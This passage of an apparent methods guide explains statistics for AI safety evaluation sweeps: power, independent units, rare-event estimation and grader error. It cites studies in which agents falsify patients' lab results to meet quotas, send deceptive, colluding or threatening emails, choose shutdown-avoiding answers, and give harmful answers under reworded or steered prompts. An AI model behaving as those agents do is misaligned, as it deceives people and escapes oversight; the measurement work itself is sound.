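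Even with pairing, adding runs can reduce the smallest detectable effect only so far. With unlimited runs, the only remaining variance is ω², so the smallest effect that 20 scenarios can detect is 2.80 × 5 / √20, or about 3.1 points. Detecting a two-point effect takes at least 50 scenarios, because (2.80 × 5 / 2)² is slightly more than 49 when the multiplier isn't rounded to 2.80. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researcher also has to estimate the spread of effects from the same few scenarios. A t-test accounts for this, and raises the smallest detectable effect to 3.3 points for 20 scenarios and the minimum for a two-point effect to 52 scenarios.

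Fifty scenarios are enough only if the number of runs is unlimited. Detecting the two-point effect takes about 280 runs per scenario in each arm with 60 scenarios, and about 60 runs per scenario in each arm with 100. The best way to divide a limited budget between scenarios and runs depends on what new scenarios cost, which is discussed in "Planning a sweep on a fixed budget".

These calculations need a value for ω², which is hard to estimate from a small pilot. With five runs per arm, run-to-run noise alone gives the measured effect in a single scenario a standard deviation of about 18 points. A true spread of 5 points between scenarios would barely increase it. Miller suggests estimating the variance components from earlier data with many runs per question. Without such data, a researcher can repeat the power calculation for several plausible spreads, just as for an unknown baseline rate.

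### Variation that pairing leaves behind

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives evidence that gaps vary between groups of questions. Kotawala took the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and compared each model with the next one down. A comparison counted as "resolved" if the test had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Like post-hoc power, this measure only restates the p-value for a single pair, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it helps show how much an assumption matters.

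When Kotawala treated the questions as independent, 4 of the 9 comparisons were unresolved. Treating each subject as a cluster left 6 unresolved. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart, and if the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to separate them. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, so clustering by subject raised the estimate to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

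The intraclass correlation of the difference between those two models was 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, that gives a design effect above 30. A small correlation can therefore matter a lot when the clusters are large, as they would be in a sweep with hundreds of runs per scenario.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

Kotawala also describes a mistake that researchers can easily make when they plan a paired comparison. For two models answering the same yes/no questions once each, the variance of the paired difference is:

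```
p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2r√[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]
```

The correlation r measures how often the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, so it differs from ρ. If the models score 65% and 60% and r is 0.30, the variance is about 0.327, and the sample-size formula gives 1,028 questions.

The shortcut multiplies the sample size from a calculator for unpaired comparisons by (1 − r). This works if the calculator includes the variance of both arms. If it includes only one arm, in the form 7.85/h², the calculator gives 736 and the shortcut gives 515, about half the correct number. Half the required sample gives about 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala proves that the ratio of the shortcut's number to the correct one approaches one half as the gap shrinks, and finds a median ratio of 0.50 across 40 real comparisons between models.

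Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all give 736. This is doubtful for at least pwr, because its formula for two independent samples is 15.7/h², which gives about 1,470 per arm and leads to the correct answer after the multiplication. The mistake may be less common than suggested by Kotawala, who makes no claim about how often it appears in published work. It is safest to calculate the variance of the paired differences directly.

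Ignoring the pairing altogether causes the opposite error. Across the same 40 comparisons, an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is the paired one above.

### Identical runs of a coding benchmark

Run-to-run noise is large enough to matter even in benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. It combined three models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that let a model use tools, and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations ran ten times on every task, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

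Across the ten runs with the same setup, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3-32B with one scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who saw only those two scores could easily conclude that the model had improved.

Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same scaffold, because rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can change which word is most likely. In one task, two runs at temperature 0 matched for the first 93 *tokens*, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. One run then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the problem. Lowering the temperature also changed what the benchmark measured. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4%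 to 20.4% with one scaffold, which supports Miller's warning.

The median standard deviation between identical runs was 1.5 points. Based on that figure, we estimated earlier that detecting a two-point difference takes 9 full runs per agent, or 4,500 trajectories at 500 tasks per run. Detecting a one-point difference takes an estimated 36 runs, or 18,000 trajectories per agent.

The standard deviation in this calculation comes from repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so it excludes variance from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run had used 500 fresh tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Roughly half of the variance in that model's results therefore lies between tasks, though an estimate from ten runs is imprecise.

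Nine runs are enough to show that one agent is two points better than another on these 500 tasks, but they may not be enough to show that it is better at fixing software in general. If the gap between the agents varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers using 500 tasks couldn't reliably detect an average gap below 2.5 points, however many times they ran each one.

### Choosing the independent unit

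Whether to treat the scenarios as fixed depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A company that has found 20 situations its product must handle may care only about those 20. Variation in the effect between scenarios then doesn't count as error, and about 154 runs per scenario in each arm would be enough to detect the two-point effect in the running example. But most sweeps aim to describe how a model behaves in situations of a certain kind, so their scenarios are a sample of those situations.

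The *independent unit* is whatever the researcher would have to draw afresh to test the claim again:

| Claim | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| The prompt changes this model's behaviour in these 20 scenarios | Trajectory |
| The prompt changes this model's behaviour in situations like these | Scenario |
| This way of training a model reduces the behaviour | Training run |
| The prompt changes the behaviour of language models in general | Model, or model family if related models behave alike |

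In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patients' lab results to meet a recruitment quota. Each scenario has two versions, one that tells the agent it must reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive. The researchers ran each version once on each of 12 models.

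They calculated confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data. They drew 40 scenarios at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated every rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Each time they drew a scenario, they included both of its versions, because the two share most of their content.

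GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 21.2% of its 80 runs, with a bootstrap interval of 10.0% to 33.8%. Treating the runs as independent would give a narrower interval, about 12% to 30%. The wider interval makes sense because the model did the same thing in both versions of 35 of the 40 scenarios, so the second version added little information.

Comparisons between models were more precise because all the models faced the same scenarios. Grok-4.20 had a rate of 62.8% and Qwen3.6-27B had 43.8%. Their separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference runs from 5.2 to 32.9 points, which excludes zero. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the same observed rate, but the interval for their difference runs from −16.2 to +16.2 points. A benchmark of 40 scenarios can detect large differences between models, but it can't show that two models are about equally safe.

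The choice of unit also matters when comparing the two versions. Across all 12 models, a model broke the rule only when told it must reach the target in 50 cases, and only under the softer wording in 30. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired yes/no data, uses only these 80 cases. The p-value would be about 0.03 if they were all independent, but they come from 40 scenarios that every model faced, and a scenario in which a firm order leads one model to break the rule probably has the same effect on others. A bootstrap over scenarios would be a fairer test, and a hierarchical model could account for scenarios and models together.

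Because Li and colleagues ran each version once, they can't separate a scenario's true rate from chance. They used temperature 0 to reduce the randomness, but the coding results above suggest that some remained. For a fixed number of trajectories, one run per version is still reasonable if the aim is to generalise to new scenarios, but identifying unusual scenarios requires repeated runs.

Similar scenarios can produce very different rates of rule-breaking. In one of the 40, the agent checks statistical results for a journal submission, and the models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs. In another, the agent does nearly the same job for a grant renewal, and the rate was 4.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the institutional setting may explain the gap, but two scenarios can't establish that because they also differ in other details. A researcher who had written only one of them would have reached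 a very different conclusion about the same models depending on which one it was.

Rewording a prompt takes less work than writing a new scenario, but it can be a poor substitute. Suppose a researcher rewrites three base prompts in 26 ways each and runs every version four times on 14 models. The resulting 4,368 trajectories still come from three base situations, so they can't show whether the result holds in a fourth. The researcher can use the rewordings to check whether the result depends on phrasing, but only by also running the original prompts many times. Without those repeated runs, the researcher can't tell whether a change in the rate is larger than the change between two batches of the same prompt.

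Deciding which scenarios are similar enough to form a cluster takes judgement. Kotawala repeated the MMLU-Pro analysis with different clusters. Random groups left 4 of the 9 comparisons unresolved, the same number as treating the questions as independent. Splitting each subject in half left 5, whole subjects left 6, and grouping questions by difficulty left all 9. The difficulty groups are the least convincing, because they were based on the same models' scores and there were only four of them. Subjects are easier to defend, since someone writing a new exam could plausibly choose different ones. In a sweep, scenarios that share a base situation should at least count as possibly correlated, even if their wording has little in common.

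Research on training methods adds another level of sampling, the training run. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data could stop a model from becoming broadly harmful when it learned a narrow bad habit. They collected 100 answers to each of 8 questions from every trained model. They repeated the training three times in each setting and calculated error bars across the three resulting models.

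Each setting therefore has 2,400 answers but a sample size of three, the number of trained models. The model is the right unit for a claim about the training method, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. More answers from the same three models would describe those models better but would not show how a fourth would behave.

Three models are also very few for estimating uncertainty. If the bootstrap that Tan and colleagues used for rates drew from the three models' averages, as their description implies, the 95% interval runs from the lowest average to the highest. This is because a resample picks the lowest model all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time. A t-interval has better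 coverage if the results are roughly normal, but it extends about 2.5 sample standard deviations either side of the average. The effects were large, with the added instruction almost eliminating the broad misbehaviour, so three training runs may well have been enough. Detecting a change of a few points would usually take many more runs, and each one means training another model.

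## Rare behaviours and graders that make mistakes

In the running example so far, the behaviour occurs in about one trajectory in ten and the grader is always right. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are much rarer, and a sweep may record no cases at all. Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real cases.

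### What zero occurrences show

If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance that none of n independent trajectories shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. Zero occurrences in 100 trajectories give an upper bound of about 3% on the rate. Zero in all 20,000 trajectories of the running example would give a bound of about 0.015%, or 150 cases in a million conversations. The Wilson interval for 0 of 100 reached 3.7% because it is two-sided, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% error probability on one side.

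The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a behaviour. A researcher needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once. With 1,000 runs, the researcher would miss it 37% of the time, and with 100 runs, about 90%.

If 20 scenarios with 100 runs each produce no occurrences of a behaviour, its average rate across those 20 scenarios is probably below 0.15%. The bound is much weaker for similar, untested scenarios. In the worst case, each scenario either always triggers the behaviour or never does, so the 2,000 runs amount to only 20 observations, and up to 14% of similar scenarios could still trigger it.

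Even rewording a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

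Testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the requests it would sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when they answered once, always choosing the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

Researchers who find no instances of a behaviour sometimes alter the scenario until it appears, which causes other problems (see "How many comparisons produce false and exaggerated findings").

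### Comparing two rare rates

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0 of 100 control trajectories and in 4 of 100 with the changed prompt. The usual test, based on the normal distribution, gives a p-value of 0.04. Fisher's exact test gives 0.12, because if the prompt made no difference, all four would fall in the same group about one time in eight.

By the same reasoning, five occurrences in one arm and none in the other give a p-value of about 0.06, and six give about 0.03. With two equal arms of 100 or more trajectories, Fisher's test therefore can't reach significance until the behaviour has occurred at least six times in total. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 trajectories per arm, so that one comparison would need more than twice the budget of the whole running example.

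Zeros cause a different problem in *logistic regression*, a common way to analyse many cells at once. It models the logarithm of the odds of the behaviour as a sum of terms, such as terms for the actor, the scenario and the prompt. If the behaviour never occurs in the control arm, the odds there are zero and their logarithm is minus infinity. The fit keeps improving as the estimated effect of the prompt grows, so no finite estimate is best. Most software stops at some large number and reports a very large standard error. If the behaviour occurs in 0 of 100 samples in the control arm and 20 of 100 with the prompt, Fisher's test gives a p-value below one in a million, but the standard regression output can show a p-value close to 1.

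*Firth's method* keeps the estimates finite by penalising extreme values. For a simple comparison of two arms, this means adding half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence to each arm. If the behaviour occurs in 0 of 100 runs in one arm and 4 of 100 in the other, the resulting odds ratio is about 9. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. Neither method can extract an odds ratio from a cell with zeros in both arms, and the AI Security Institute's sweep had many such cells (see "Pooling models and scenarios in one analysis").

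### Forecasting from the most extreme queries

It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate such rates indirectly, either by extrapolating from less extreme cases or by making the behaviour more common and correcting for the increase.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from *elicitation probabilities*. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the evaluation:

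```
ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b
```

Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries halved the exponent, so the method predicts 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

They tested this on Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

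The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Measuring this takes little compute, but it is only a proxy for how likely the model is to give useful instructions in any wording.

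Another test was closer to a behaviour sweep. The researchers forecast how often a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that avoids shutdown. They made forecasts only where no prompt in the evaluation set had produced the misaligned answer. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts from the bell curve.

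The method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line, which is hard to check with a fit to only ten points. It also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the evaluation, which would not hold if people changed their requests after each refusal.

### Making rare behaviours more common

*Importance sampling* draws responses from a model that misbehaves more often, then reweights them. Angell and colleagues altered the internal activations of a model so that it refused less. They weighted each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a response, that response counts as a thousandth of a case:

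```
estimated rate = average of [P_original / P_altered × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)]
```

On five small open-weight models, estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers report that they can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. But direct sampling is a weak check on the rarest cases. At a rate of one in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 contains one occurrence on average, and the comparison left out requests for which the direct sample contained none. Some of the estimates are below one in a billion, and the experiment could not confirm them.

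Importance sampling relies on the altered model producing, reasonably often, every kind of harmful response that the original can produce. If it rarely produces one kind, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will be too low while looking precise. Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's weights and tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. In a long agent trajectory, the importance weight is a product of thousands of probability ratios, so a few trajectories would probably dominate the average.

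They also used their estimates to predict the worst case on unseen queries, with good results. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides of the split. Predicting the results for entirely new requests would be harder.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) bias the sampling without altering the model. Their program cuts a response short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change using a rule that favours extreme responses. They then reweight the results to remove the bias. They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, by measuring how often it wrote text that was hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, biased sampling could measure far rarer outcomes than direct sampling.

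Doubling the length of the sampling chains changed some estimates for the rarest behaviours by nearly 100%, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The method assumes that the chains run long enough to converge, and it needs a graded score, such as readability. If a behaviour is either present or absent, the score can't guide the sampler until the behaviour occurs, so the researcher has to find a graded substitute.

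*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one response in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, then one response in a million reaches the sixth. The researcher estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies the results.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activations of models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the chance that a model would output a particular token, when the true chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method was less biased than the strongest earlier one, which tended to overestimate and was therefore the better choice when they penalised underestimates heavily. Other estimators often returned exactly zero because they found no input that triggered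 the token. Splitting avoided most of these failures, but it relies on a fitted distribution of activations resembling the real one.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting on models they could access only through prompts, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the chance of extremely long responses from as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates apply to artificial prompts, which they built by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. Building the prompts with a different model changed the results substantially, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

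*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single response. The method samples only from the original model and regularly shifts sampling effort towards partial responses that look likely to end in the behaviour. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, but the gain depends on the model's internal signals picking out the right partial responses.

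Most of these experiments used single responses, many from small models. For long agent trajectories, researchers still have to rely mainly on direct sampling and the rule of three.

### How grader errors shrink a real difference

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of clean trajectories that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, the observed rate combines real cases and false alarms:

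```
observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)
```

Subtracting one arm's observed rate from the other's gives:

```
observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference
```

With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the multiplier is 0.88. A true rise from 1% to 2% then looks like this:

| | Control arm | Changed-prompt arm | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
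| True rate | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.00 |
| Real cases flagged | 0.90% | 1.80% | 0.90 |
| False alarms | 1.98% | 1.96% | −0.02 |
| Observed rate | 2.88% | 3.76% | 0.88 |

The behaviour's true rate has doubled, but the observed rate rises by less than a third because more than two thirds of the flags in the control arm are false alarms. Detecting the change with 80% power takes about 6,500 trajectories per arm, compared with 2,315 with a perfect grader.

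Most of the increase comes from the false alarms, which more than double the variance. The smaller gap alone would add only about 29%. Specificity therefore matters much more than sensitivity for a rare behaviour. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would reduce the required sample size to about 5,500, while raising the specificity to 99.8% would reduce it to about 3,000. The same grader increases the requirement less when the behaviour is more common. For 10% against 12%, the requirement rises from 3,838 to about 5,200.

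Missed cases also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. If the grader flags none of n trajectories, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(n × sensitivity), so a grader that misses half of all cases doubles the bound.

False alarms could also explain some of the answers that Angell and colleagues counted as harmful when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The researchers acknowledge that judge errors could affect their estimates.

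### Three judges of the same messages

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rate can depend on the grader. The study examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Three language models judged every email, with help from a program that checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

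| Which emails count as misaligned | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge | 12.6% |
| Flagged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.5% |
| Flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.4% |
| Flagged by at least two judges | 10.5% |
| Flagged by all three | 7.4% |
| Flagged by any of the three | 16.6% |

The three judges had similar overall rates but often flagged different emails. The other two judges each gave the same broad label as the main judge about 93% to 94% of the time. Because most emails are harmless, judges would often agree by chance. Two judges who flagged 12.6% and 11.5% of emails at random would agree on whether to flag about 79% of them. Among flagged emails, any two judges agreed only 73% to 75% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had failed to pick out a claim for the program to check.

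To test the judges, one researcher labelled 50 emails by hand. The main judge's sensitivity was 57.1% and its specificity 97.7%, which correspond to 4 of 7 misaligned emails and 42 of 43 others. Seven cases are far too few to measure sensitivity, because a Wilson interval for 4 of 7 runs from 25% to 84%. All three judges gave the 50 emails the same broad labels, so they missed the same three misaligned ones, and adding judges doesn't correct errors that they share.

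The choice of judge also affected whether a result was statistically significant. Li and colleagues tested whether agents sent more misaligned emails to agents built on models from the same company. The odds ratio was 1.12 with the main judge's labels, 1.44 with Gemini's and 1.71 with GPT's, and only the last was significantly different from 1. Someone who had used only the GPT judge would probably have reported an effect. Li and colleagues reasonably treat the question as unresolved.

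### Correcting the rate with hand labels

If a researcher knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula for the observed rate gives the true one:

```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

For the trading agents, this correction raises the estimate from 12.6% to 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on 50 hand labels, which leave a lot of uncertainty. The correction is also only a rough guide, because the sensitivity and specificity apply only to the judge's reading of the text, while the final labels also depend on the program's checks against the records.

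A second approach is to have people label a random subsample, subtract the grader's rate on that subsample from theirs, and add the difference to the grader's rate for the full sample. Suppose the true rate is 10%, the grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and it grades 10,000 trajectories, of which people also label 500. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points from the 500 human labels alone. People would have to label about 1,400 trajectories to match that precision without the grader.

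Comparing two arms this way requires hand labels in both. Detecting the rise from 10% to 12% would take at least 1,130 hand labels per arm, even if the grader scored an unlimited number of trajectories. With human labels alone, it would take 3,838 per arm.

Random subsamples work poorly for very rare behaviours, because at a rate of 1%, 500 trajectories contain only about five real cases. The researcher can instead label most of the flagged trajectories and a random sample of the rest, as in the *SysAdmin* review, and weight each group's results by the group's full size. The sample of unflagged trajectories has to be large, because each missed case found there represents many others.

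### Errors that differ between arms

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, its mistakes can hide an effect but can't create one, because a true difference of zero multiplied by 0.88 is still zero. If the error rates differ between arms, the grader's mistakes can create an apparent effect where none exists.

Suppose the changed prompt mentions a threat of shutdown but has no effect on the behaviour, whose true rate is 10% in both arms. The actor's responses now refer to the threat, which raises the grader's false alarm rate from 2% to 4%. The observed rate is then 10.8% with the original prompt and 12.6% with the changed one, a gap almost as large as the real effect in the running example.

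More data make this worse. The false gap would rarely be significant with 100 trajectories per arm, but with 10,000 per arm it would be significant about 98% of the time. The confidence interval would narrow around 1.8 points, although the true effect is zero.

The same thing can happen when comparing actors, for example if a judge is lenient towards its own model family or suspicious of a particular writing style. Li and colleagues replaced the names of models and companies in the emails before the judges read them. The main judge flagged 38.1% of the emails written by its own model, the highest share for any of the 13 models, which makes leniency towards itself unlikely. But it may have been too harsh or too lenient towards other models, and 50 hand labels were too few to measure its errors for each model.

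Hiding the arm from the grader helps when the trajectory doesn't reveal it. Otherwise the researcher needs enough hand labels to estimate the grader's errors separately for each arm and each actor in the comparison. The labellers shouldn't know which arm a trajectory came from either, since a visible threat could bias them too.

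## How many comparisons produce false and exaggerated findings

Even with a perfect grader, a sweep with 100 comparisons will almost certainly contain some false effects. Small samples also exaggerate the real effects that researchers find. Both problems get worse when researchers decide what to test or report after seeing the data.

### Counting false positives

If the changed prompt has no effect in any of the 100 cells, the sweep will still produce about 5 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Fourteen independent tests are enough to make at least one false positive more likely than not.

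*Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes a study that made 90 comparisons between male and female animals and found five significant differences. Chance alone would produce an average of 4.5. Some of the five may be real, but the count is not evidence that any are.

The number of tests is not always obvious. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate analysis to each of 253 combinations of model and environment, and counted the combinations in which each circumstance had at least one significant effect. Human oversight was either present or absent, which allows one comparison, while the calendar date had eight values, which allow 28. If the date made no difference and each comparison had a 5% false positive rate, at least one of the 28 would be significant about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't adjust for this, so the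 counts for different circumstances aren't comparable.

The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the tests are independent, provided each test is valid on its own. (A test that ignores the correlation between runs of one scenario isn't valid, and will produce more than 5% false positives.) But when tests share data, false positives tend to occur together.

Suppose a researcher compares many changed prompts with one control arm of 100 trajectories, and none of the changes has any effect. If the behaviour appears 10 times in the control arm, as expected, only about 1% of the prompts will differ significantly from the control. If it happens to appear only 4 times, any prompt with 12 or more occurrences will differ significantly, and about 30% of the prompts will have that many.

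If a sweep compares 100 changed prompts with a single control arm, and all arms are the same size, the expected number of false positives is still 5. The chance of at least one falls from 99.4% with independent tests to about 78%, but roughly one sweep in twenty will have 20 or more, which would almost never happen if the tests were independent.

Shared scenarios can have the same effect. Suppose the changed prompt raises the behaviour in some scenarios and lowers it in others, with an average effect of zero. If the researcher happens to write too many scenarios of the first kind, the prompt will seem to raise the behaviour in every actor that reacts similarly. In the extreme case, all 20 actors give identical results within each scenario family, so the 100 tests amount to five. The chance of any false positive is then 23%, but each false positive appears in 20 cells. An effect that appears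 in 15 of 20 models in one scenario family is therefore weaker evidence than 15 independent findings, especially if many of the models come from the same developer.

### Low power makes more of the findings false

The share of significant results that are false depends on alpha, power and π, the share of tests in which there is a real effect:

```
share false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]
```

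If 10 of the 100 cells have a real effect, the other 90 produce 4.5 false positives on average, whatever the power:

| Power | Real effects detected | False positives | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 10% | 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

Collecting more trajectories would add real detections without removing any false positives. A stricter alpha would remove false positives but also reduce power (see "Corrections for many tests and what they cost in trajectories").

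### Significant estimates are too large

A significant result can also mislead when the effect is real. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating two quantities alongside power. The *Type S (sign) error rate* is the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The *exaggeration ratio*, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect.

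The researcher assumes a true effect D, takes the standard error s of the estimate, and asks what would happen if someone repeated the study many times. If the estimates follow a normal distribution and D is positive:

```
power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)
Type S error rate = Φ(−D/s − 1.96) / power
```

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The first term in the power formula is the chance of a significant estimate in the right direction, and the second is the chance of one in the wrong direction. The easiest way to find the exaggeration ratio is to simulate many estimates, discard those that aren't significant, and average the sizes of the rest.

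Suppose a researcher collects 200 trajectories per arm and the true rates are 10% and 12%. The standard error of the gap is 3.1 points, so only an observed gap beyond about 6.1 points is significant. The two-point effect is 0.64 standard errors, which gives a 9.3% chance of a significant rise and a 0.5% chance of a significant fall. Power is therefore about 10%, and roughly one significant result in twenty has the wrong sign. Significant estimates average about 7.6 points in size, nearly four times the true effect.

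| Trajectories per arm | Power | Smallest significant gap (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 8.7 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 200 | 10% | 6.1 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 500 | 17% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 3,838 | 80% | 1.4 | 1.1 | almost none |

Wrong signs are rare unless power is very low, but exaggeration is still substantial at 30% power. As a rough guide, Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power and wrong signs below 10%.

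One of Gelman and Carlin's examples also involves a two-point effect. A study before the 2012 US presidential election reported that voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. These figures imply a standard error of 8.1 points. Few people change their voting intentions during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered two points the upper end of what was plausible. With a true effect of that size, the study had 6% power. A significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would overstate the size of the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average.

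The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study, because using the observed 17 points would only give post-hoc power. The smallest effect that matters is a sensible basis for choosing a sample size, but it can mislead a researcher judging a significant result, because the true effect may be much smaller than that.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures help little with designing studies or interpreting results. It suggests reporting the smallest estimate that could be significant, or correcting the estimate for bias, instead of calculating an exaggeration ratio. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) is surprised that Gelman sees the calculations as mainly rhetorical and wouldn't use them in practice, since the original paper recommends them quite forcefully. The table's arithmetic still holds, but for a finished sweep its most useful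 column is probably the smallest significant gap, because it barely depends on a guess about the true effect. If that gap is 8.7 points and nobody expects an effect above three, any significant result is an overestimate.

### An estimate that shrank and changed sign

Estimates can also be exaggerated without a significance test, if researchers focus on the ones that look large. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) tested whether access to records of past incidents helped an AI agent repair faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The researchers deliberately introduced faults and scored the agent from 0 to 1 on whether it detected, diagnosed and fixed each one without causing further damage.

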